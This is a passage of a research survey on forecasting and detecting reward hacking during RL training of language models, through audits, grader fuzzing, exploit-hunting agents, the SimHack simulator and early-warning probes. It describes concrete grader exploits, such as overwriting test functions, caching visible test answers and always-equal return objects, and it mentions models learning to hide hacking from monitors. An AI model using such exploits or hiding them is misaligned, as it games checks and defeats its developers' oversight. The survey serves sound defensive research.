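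In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by changing the model's weights. The events, such as the presence of particular tokens, had probabilities as low as one in a billion, and the models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For token events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the compute used to train the altered model. It works without examples of the event but requires a smooth score that increases as the model gets closer to producing the event. Such a score may be hard to define for a reward hack that depends on how a whole program behaves.

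Both methods depend on the proposal covering the most likely ways for the event to happen. Suppose a policy uses an exploit deliberately in one response per 10,000 and accidentally in nine per 10,000. If the proposal produces only the deliberate kind, the estimate will be ten times too low, and nothing in the samples will indicate an error. Long responses make the problem worse because the probability ratios multiply across tokens. A 5% difference at every token compounds to a factor of about 17,000 over 200 tokens.

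EleutherAI ran into this problem when it applied importance sampling to reward hacking. The researchers gradually fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on some kinds of coding exploit and tracked how often the model used other kinds. To build the proposal, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploit solutions without reasoning, then had it reason before answering. They gave the opening words of its reasoning to the original model, which wrote the rest. They call this method reasoning interpolation.

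| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Rate from direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. Estimates became reasonably accurate only once exploits were common enough to count directly, and some later ones gave probabilities above 100%.

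The most likely cause is that most of the early exploits were accidents. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the successful exploits came after reasoning with no words such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 17% at checkpoint 44. The borrowed reasoning was about exploiting the grader from the start, so it did not reflect how most early exploits arose.

EleutherAI had more success using the trend in the estimates to predict, from early checkpoints, whether the rate of each kind of exploit would later exceed 10%. Reasoning interpolation achieved an AUROC of 1.00, while openings written by Claude achieved 0.52, little better than guessing.

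This was an easy test, as EleutherAI acknowledges. It had six positive cases and ten negative ones, and eight of the negatives came from training on data without exploits. The task was therefore mostly to distinguish a model that was learning to exploit from one that wasn't. The models also learned by fine-tuning on examples, not by reinforcement learning, so they never had to find an exploit themselves.

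Before training, plain sampling is the more reliable way to measure a policy's propensity to exploit, down to about one in 10,000. Importance sampling could help with rarer exploits, but a low estimate from it isn't good evidence of safety. A high estimate is more convincing if it is stable across several different proposal distributions.

### From a few prompts to many

A training run usually covers many more prompts than an audit, and some of them may be much more likely to elicit an exploit. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to extrapolate from a small set of prompts to the worst prompt in a much larger one. They first measure the probability p that each prompt elicits the behaviour, then convert it to the score

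ψ = −ln(−ln p).

Extreme-value theory suggests that the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The forecasting method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability, p, of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The tenfold increase in prompts has reduced −ln p by a third. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst prompt in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

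Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for up to 90,000. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The method's errors were more often overestimates of the risk, which are safer, but it underestimated the risk in 34% of cases.

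A similar forecast could help predict exploits because GRPO compares rollouts within a prompt. An exploit that is extremely rare on average may be common on a few unusual prompts, where training can reinforce it and then spread it to other prompts. The method is seriously limited for this purpose because it assumes a fixed model and prompts drawn from the same distribution, while reinforcement learning changes the model at every step. It can forecast which prompts will produce the first exploits, but not how rewarding those exploits will change the policy.

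### Fuzzing the grader

Fuzzing, a standard technique in software testing, runs a program on many unusual inputs to find those it handles wrongly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to graders for arithmetic, code and tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software). The method alters answers in systematic ways, such as making code print the expected output instead of returning it, and submits each altered answer to an ordinary grader and a stricter one. An answer that the ordinary grader accepts and the stricter one rejects is a candidate exploit.

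Ray's deliberately faulty graders accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. These figures depend on which faults and alterations Ray chose, so they aren't estimates for real graders. The results on fixes are more useful. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the false-positive rate in arithmetic from 83% to 23%, and stricter number matching removed the remaining false positives. For code, ignoring printed output cut the rate from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests brought it to zero on the cases tested.

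Ray also tested existing checkers. Math-Verify, which is widely used, accepted ten of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the correct value without properly giving it as the final answer. Another checker accepted none of them but could read fewer answer formats. A third rejected all 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse them, so this result doesn't show that it would catch a well-formed wrong call. A low false-positive rate is therefore informative only if the grader could parse the answers it rejected.

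With the faulty graders, a random search through a fixed set of answer templates found an exploit within four attempts in every arithmetic and tool-call trial. A real policy doesn't draw from such a set, so this result is weak evidence of how soon training would find the same exploits. Fuzzing provides a list of candidate exploits and the false-positive rates, but the audit still has to measure how likely the policy is to produce each exploit.

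A single error rate for the whole grader also cannot replace the list. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse when the grader accepted wrong answers from an asymmetric range around the correct value. A symmetric version that made strictly more errors led only to a plateau.

False-positive rates may also become outdated as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi report that one grader without access to a reference answer correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. They suspect that, for this reason, tests on a fixed set of answers understate exploitable errors, but nobody has measured the effect directly during reinforcement learning.

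### Exploits that nobody has listed

An audit can forecast only the exploits on its list. One way to extend the list is to have a language model attack the grader. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a dedicated agent that was given examples of known exploits and asked to look for more in the coding environments. It found many that had not been seen in training or covered by the clean-up. These were fixed, and the search was repeated until the agent found no more exploits in any environment.

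They still checked for new exploits throughout training because they expected the policy to discover some that the agent had missed. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts, but the grader also set their reward to zero, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the search. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on another large training run, gives clearer evidence that searches before training are incomplete. The team audited its environments beforehand but still made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some fixes repaired broken tasks, and others closed leaks, such as feedback that revealed the names of hidden tests.

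*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stronger models find exploits that a weaker one misses. The relatively weak GPT-5.6-Luna searched for exploits in 102 terminal tasks and repaired the graders, for up to 15 rounds. Stronger models then attacked the repaired graders. Claude Opus 5's success rate fell from 70% to 12% of attempts without access to the grader's code, and from 99% to 63% with access.

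The weaker model's search helped, but it left many exploits that a stronger model could find. Luna's search was also more effective when it had access to the code. Opus 5, working with the code, later succeeded in 63% of its attempts if Luna had searched with the code, and in 91% if Luna had searched without it. A developer who can't use a stronger model should at least let the searcher read the grader. To isolate the effect of model strength, we'd have to compare searchers with the same access and budget.

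Each reported exploit also needs checking, because an attacker asked to cheat may solve the task properly. In a separate audit, Zeng and colleagues used a language model to confirm exploits in 409 of 1,860 tasks, and found no errors when they reviewed 49 of these by hand. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) instead runs each exploit on a set of software-repair tasks and compares it with the correct patch. Running the code is safer where possible, because in a test the paper cites, a language model recognised malicious patches with only 55.4% accuracy.

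A stronger searcher will also find exploits that the policy would never produce. Jones and colleagues make the same point about optimising prompts, which can uncover behaviours too rare to matter in practice and miss others. An exploit that requires more skill than the policy has may have no effect on the run, but the developer should still add it to the list and measure the policy's propensity to use it, as with any other exploit.

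If a reliable measure of the true reward is available, the developer has a simpler way to check for unlisted exploits than searching for particular patterns. The developer can sample the policy on its training prompts and count every response that the grader accepts and the true measure rejects. After removing the listed exploits, the remainder gives the combined exposure of everything else, including honest mistakes that happen to pass. If 4,000 samples of the starting policy contain no such response, the zero-hit bound of 0.075% applies to all its unlisted exploits together.

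## Forecasting from smaller runs and early checkpoints

An audit measures the starting policy and the grader without any training, so it can't show how the learning rate, task order or number of rollouts will affect an exploit. Deng and colleagues account for these settings with SimHack, which learns how hacking spreads in a few low-compute training runs and then simulates a high-compute run before it starts. It forecasts the onset of hacking, as defined by their 50% threshold.

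### How SimHack works

SimHack doesn't model the network's weights. For each training prompt, it stores the probabilities that a rollout is correct, a hack or something else. The starting values come from sampling the starting policy, with 1,024 rollouts per prompt in the main experiments. The simulator then repeats the training loop, using these probabilities in place of a language model:

1. It selects the prompts that the recipe schedules for the step.
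2. It draws the rollouts for each prompt at random from the three probabilities. With 10% correct answers and 1% hacks, a group of 16 might contain two correct answers, no hacks and 14 others.
3. It compares each rollout's reward with the rest of its group, as GRPO does.
4. It updates the probabilities for every prompt, including prompts outside the batch.

The update works on log-odds. For each prompt, one offset records how far training has shifted the log-odds of a correct answer relative to "other", and another does the same for a hack. Leaving out some smoothing over time, each offset changes according to

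new offset = (1 + ηA) × old offset + ηb,

where η follows the recipe's learning rate, and A and b depend on the rollouts just drawn. The multiplicative term A strengthens or weakens the changes that training has already made, while the additive term b introduces new ones. All offsets start at zero, so the first changes come entirely from b. If a prompt starts with 10% correct answers and 1% hacks, offsets of 1 for correct answers and 3 for hacks would raise these shares to about 20% and 15%.

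A and b also include the influence of one prompt on another. SimHack gives each behaviour on each prompt a short list of numbers for its effect on others (the sender) and another for its response to them (the receiver). It averages the sender lists of the sampled correct answers and hacks, weighted by advantage, and multiplies the result by each receiver list. A rewarded hack on one problem can therefore make hacking more likely on problems that the policy hasn't yet tried. With 992 problems in the environment, a separate number for every pair would require almost a million values for each combination of behaviours, far more than the short lists need.

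SimHack fits these lists to a few reference runs by choosing the values that make the recorded behaviour most probable. It then simulates the new recipe many times with different random draws, which produces a distribution of onsets.

SimHack's design is similar to the plain plateau law. How much a hack contributes to b depends on how often the policy samples it and how large its advantage is, so a rare hack starts slowly. SimHack adds the influence between prompts and learns the strength of that influence from data.

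### Forecasts for a larger model

Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, using about 9,000 GPU-hours. In 305 of the runs, the model could redefine the function that tests its program, a loophole they call Overwrite. The other 20 runs used the Lazy loophole, in which a program can store the answers to the visible examples.

For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten Overwrite runs of the smaller model, all with the same task order. They then forecast the larger model's median onset for eight recipes, using 100 simulations for each. As a comparison, they repeatedly split each recipe's ten real runs in half and used the median of one half to predict the other.

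| Recipe for the 4-billion-parameter model | Error of SimHack | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order 2 | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most hackable problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most hackable problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 16 | 19.3% | 40.3% |
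| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs. The reference runs used random order 2, but the forecast for that order was no more accurate than most of the others, which suggests that SimHack learned something more general than the course of one schedule.

The zeros for the lower learning rate probably mean that hacking didn't reach 50% in those runs. Such runs count as reaching onset at the last step, so a forecast of "not yet" scores as perfectly accurate. Excluding this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

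The comparison with real runs is also less surprising than it looks, because chance affects both halves of each split. If we used averages instead of medians, the average of all ten runs would lie midway between the averages of the two halves. A prediction equal to that overall average would be half as far from the held-out runs as the other five runs are. Half of 23.5% is about 12%, so 11.3% is roughly the lowest error that ten real runs per recipe can show.

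A cautious developer would care more about early onsets, such as the step by which hacking has come to dominate a fifth of the runs. SimHack was only slightly better than the real runs at forecasting these, with an average loss of 7.9% compared with 8.3%, on a measure that penalises a late forecast four times as heavily as an early one. With 32 rollouts per prompt, SimHack's loss was nearly four times that of the real runs.

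The ten reference runs used about 133 GPU-hours, less than three average runs of the larger model. That figure excludes sampling from the starting policy, which took about a million rollouts, roughly as many as 20 runs of the larger model generate. Sampling takes less compute than training, and the same samples can be reused for every recipe that starts from that policy. SimHack therefore saves the most compute when a developer wants to compare many recipes.

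### The number of rollouts and the order of tasks

Hacking tended to start earlier with more rollouts per prompt. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack. But in the earlier study of this loophole, Qwen3-4B already attempted it often enough for an attempt to appear within about four steps of 256 rollouts, so finding it faster can save only a few steps.

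GRPO's scaling of advantages may matter more. Suppose a hack has a small probability p on a prompt where every honest attempt fails. A group of G rollouts contains a hack with probability of about Gp, and a lone hack has an advantage of √(G − 1). Averaged over the group, the expected push towards the hack is

Gp × √(G − 1) / G = p√(G − 1).

Increasing the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 64 roughly doubles how strongly training reinforces the hack, even though the hack is no more common. This approximation holds only while Gp, the expected number of rollouts per prompt that contain the hack, is well below 1.

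Task order also had a large effect. Hacking began earlier when training started with the easiest problems than it did under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the difficult problems for later, when few correct answers compete with the hacks. This is consistent with how GRPO works, since it gives an exploit its largest advantage when the rest of the group fails.

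They then used SimHack to screen task orders they had designed to delay hacking, and trained on the four most promising. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders (one random, one with easy problems first, and two sorted by how often the starting policy hacked each problem), enough to move an onset at step 60 to about step 118. Accuracy without hacking, measured before onset, was 4.7% higher in relative terms, perhaps partly because the policy had more time to learn.

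This is good evidence that task order can delay hacking, but weaker evidence that SimHack can rank similar orders. Across the eight orders, its forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the real onsets. If all four selected orders had later onsets than all four ordinary ones, a forecast that only separated the two groups would score 0.87. Some of the delay may also come from the designers' intuition, since the experiment included no training runs on the rejected designs. Training on a few designs that SimHack rated poorly would help to show how much of the delay came from SimHack's selection.

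SimHack can also estimate which problems most spread hacking to other problems. In the Lazy environment, the grid-colouring problem ranked first. Another highly ranked problem had a solution that returned 0 for an input of 1 and otherwise returned the input. These rankings could help a developer decide which problems to inspect, though retraining without the highly ranked problems would be a stronger test of their influence.

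### What the reference runs must contain

SimHack can forecast only recipes that use the same problems as its reference runs, because its sender and receiver lists are specific to individual prompts. It also has to be fitted separately for each loophole. For Lazy, Deng and colleagues fitted a new version to five runs of the smaller model and compared it with five runs of the larger model in the same task order. The eight-recipe test covers only Overwrite.

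The method also needs a detector that can label every rollout. For Overwrite, the detector checks whether the model's test function accepts a trivial placeholder, rejects the correct solution or is weaker than the real test suite. A developer could use the detector to withhold the reward for hacks, but Deng and colleagues prefer to keep detection out of the reward because earlier work found that models trained against a monitor can learn to hide their hacking.

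The most serious restriction is that hacking must already occur in the reference runs. If the small model never finds the exploit, which could easily happen, SimHack has no examples to learn from. When Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes against the same flawed coding tests, the final hack rate was 8% with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% with 7 billion and 65% with 14 billion. Reference runs with the smallest model would have been little help in predicting the behavior of the largest.

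Timing may not change steadily with size either. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied language-model agents that collapsed during training when they received extra reward for accurate predictions. Before the experiment, the researchers forecast that weaker models would collapse sooner and the 8-billion-parameter model last. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did collapse first, at step 30, but the 8-billion-parameter model collapsed at step 65 and the 4-billion-parameter model at step 85. The researchers explain this order as a race between learning the task and learning to be predictable, since the largest model did both faster. SimHack's success in extrapolating from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters within one model family is encouraging, but it doesn't establish a general rule.

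### Why initial hack rates predict some outcomes and not others

Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher initial hack rate can take longer to reach onset than one that rarely hacks. However, Lyu and colleagues used exposure to identify the first exploit in every main run with exploitation, and rarer words generally took longer to spread in Prime Intellect's secret-word experiments. Most of the apparent conflict between these results and Deng's disappears when we separate which exploit comes first within a run from when hacking begins across different recipes.

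All the exploits in a run share the same learning rate, tasks and number of rollouts. Under the plain plateau law, the wait for a rare exploit is about 1/(2ηΔp), where η is the learning rate, Δ is the exploit's extra reward and p is its starting probability. Since η is the same for every exploit in a run, the one with the larger Δp should come first. Comparisons between recipes also depend on η, which can differ. For example, doubling an exploit's starting probability while cutting the learning rate from 7 to 3 units makes the wait about 17% longer.

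In the eight-recipe test, every run started from the same policy and so had the same initial hack rate. A forecast based on that rate alone would give all eight recipes the same onset. The initial rate still matters, and SimHack starts from the hack rate on each prompt, but a forecast also has to account for the rest of the recipe.

Lyu and colleagues kept the model size, learning rate and number of rollouts fixed, which helps explain why exposure also tracked the timing of onset in their runs. Even so, onset came earlier than forecast when they planted two exploits instead of 14. The exploits that came first were rewarded a similar number of times before onset as in the main runs, but those rewards came at 2.1 to 3.4 times the exploits' initial exposure, compared with 1.2 to 2.6 times in the main runs.

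The studies also count different things. Exposure includes only exploits that the grader accepts, while the hack rate in the Overwrite runs also includes failed attempts, as well as correct programs that come with a harmful test function. A policy could therefore have a high hack rate but low exposure. Differences in how fast an exploit spreads also affect the 50% threshold more than the much lower one Lyu and colleagues use.

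Exposure is the better guide to which known exploit a run will adopt first. Predicting when the run will adopt it requires either earlier runs with similar settings or a simulator that accounts for the differences. The two methods could be combined by using an audit to set each exploit's starting rate in SimHack, whose equations allow any number of behaviour categories. Nobody appears to have tried this, and the reference runs would need to contain enough examples of every exploit to learn from. A direct test of the explanation would cross several starting policies with several recipes and record which exploit appears first and when.

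### Warnings during training

Once a run is under way, its checkpoints may show that hacking is about to increase. This warning can give the developer time to stop the run, keep an earlier checkpoint or repair the grader, but it comes too late to help them choose the run's training recipe.

Beigi and colleagues looked for an ability that develops before visible hacking. They call it PRIME, for "proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation". A model with this ability can judge whether a program is correct, predict whether a flawed grader will accept it, and explain how the program exploits the flaw.

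PRIME is measured by showing each checkpoint a fixed set of programs that pass the incomplete tests but fail the complete ones. For each program, the checkpoint answers a question about each of the three skills without seeing any test results, and two other language models score its answers from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of programs for which all three answers score at least 4.

In the main experiment, a 14-billion-parameter coding model could fool the tests in three ways, such as by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. The model's ability to judge correctness emerged first, at about step 27, followed by its ability to predict the grader at step 47 and to explain exploits at step 103. The combined probe score passed 0.35 near step 124. The hack rate reached 25% at about step 164, some 40 steps later, and stayed there for two evaluations.

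The probe also added information to the current hack rate. Across 200 checkpoints from before the onset, Beigi and colleagues measured the average hack rate 20 steps later:

| Current hack rate | Low probe score | Medium probe score | High probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A model that hardly hacked but had a high probe score went on to hack more than a model that was already hacking 15% to 30% of the time but had a low score. This is the best evidence so far that probe scores can predict later hacking while the visible hack rate is still low. It would be stronger if the comparison also held the training step fixed, because the probe score and later hacking both rise over training. The 0.35 threshold describes these runs and still needs testing on new ones.

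A high probe score shows that a model understands the exploit, but not that the model will use it. When the experimenters switched a hacking model to the complete tests, its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its probe score stayed near 0.73, so an alarm based on the score would have stayed on. The score was still informative, because hacking returned within 22 steps once the flawed tests came back, compared with 164 steps the first time.

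The probe also needs examples of known exploits, so it may miss an unfamiliar one. Beigi and colleagues found the same three skills slightly earlier in the model's internal activations, at steps 22, 43 and 96. But they identified the activation patterns using a checkpoint from step 200, after hacking had taken over. A live warning would need patterns from an earlier run that carry over to the new one.

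Simpler signals have had mixed results. EleutherAI tracked the probability a model assigned to example exploits during fine-tuning. The trend predicted which exploits would emerge no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.45 at two early cutoffs.

Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, trained a classifier to predict when a small language model's response to a prompt would gain learned reward but lose quality by the next checkpoint. Its inputs included the current reward, two judges' scores and the response's length. The AUROC was 0.82, but only 6.6% of the test cases were such hacks. At the reported rates, the classifier raised about 180 alarms, of which 30 were correct, and missed eight hacks. The test cases came from the same runs as the classifier's training data, so it could perform worse on a new run.

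*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* tested a fixed rule on new runs. The rule raises an alarm when the policy has become less random, its predictions are almost perfect and its episodes are close to the maximum length. It raised an alarm before all three collapses caused by the prediction reward, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. The rule is specific to that kind of collapse, but a similar combination of signals might give early warning of a known exploit.

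### Critical slowing down

A more general approach comes from the study of tipping points in ecology and climate science. Picture a ball in a bowl that is slowly becoming flatter. After each small push, the ball takes longer to return to the bottom, and when the bowl is flat it no longer returns. This loss of recovery speed is called critical slowing down. In the simplest model,

next deviation = φ × current deviation + noise,

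where φ is the autocorrelation between consecutive measurements. The variance equals the noise variance divided by (1 − φ²), so a rise in φ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes it about four times as large. Rising autocorrelation and variance are therefore the standard warning signs.

*Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming* (Chauhan, 2025) applies the idea to the hack rate at five levels of problem difficulty. The method removes the trend from the hack rate and raises an alarm when the autocorrelation in a sliding window exceeds 0.7. Chauhan reports no false alarms, with warnings 700 to 2,800 steps ahead.

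The evidence is thin. Of the 20 combinations of difficulty and training method, eight led to hacking, and the reported detection rates imply that the alarm caught six of them. Even with no false alarms in the other 12, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 22%. The alarm did worst when training rewarded only the final answer, catching one case in three. Chauhan describes one set of measurements as 50 steps of real training, but doesn't explain what produced the hacking curves, which cover 10,000 steps.

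There is also a theoretical reason to expect misses, because critical slowing down requires a stable state that gradually loses its stability. On a plateau, a rare exploit that earns extra reward becomes more common from the first step, though very slowly, so there may be no stable state. The two-step coding exploit is a better candidate because training suppresses step A until the policy does step B often enough, and the suppression weakens to zero as the policy approaches that point. The warning signs could appear there if the policy still produces step A at all.

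Sampling noise makes the signs harder to see. At a true hack rate of 1%, the rate measured in 256 rollouts has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. These errors are independent from one step to the next, so they bias the measured autocorrelation towards zero.

In other fields, early warning signals often give false alarms or miss real transitions. Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, analyse a system whose stability never changes, although its variance grows a thousandfold and its autocorrelation reaches 0.9997. They also explain how a random shock can push a system out of a state that is still stable, with no slowing down beforehand. A policy that takes up an exploit after a few lucky rollouts might likewise give no warning. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes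 of systems that always show the signals but never tip.

*Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) notes that some systems recover faster as they approach a transition, so autocorrelation and variance fall. It adds that the signals don't give a precise date for the transition or identify what will change.

Experiments on collapsing populations show that a stricter alarm threshold reduces false positives but misses more collapses. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, a sensitive threshold gave warnings up to 16 days ahead, but more than half of the alarms were false positives. A stricter one reduced false positives to about 10% but caught at most 65% of the collapses. Prediction from field data is harder still, as O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) found for lakes in *Early warning signals have limited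 applicability to empirical lake data*.

Machine learning may improve on the classical signals. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on simulated tipping points. The model detected transitions earlier and more accurately than autocorrelation or variance across 14 systems from climate science, engineering and biology, none of which was a reinforcement learning run.

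Any such method would also have to beat a much simpler alarm, which is to stop the run as soon as the hack rate passes 5%. Chauhan's signal is computed from the hack rate, so a developer who can use it can already detect the exploit and could use the simpler alarm instead. A fair test would measure how much earlier the autocorrelation gives a warning than the simpler alarm does, at the same rate of false alarms, on training runs not used to choose the threshold.
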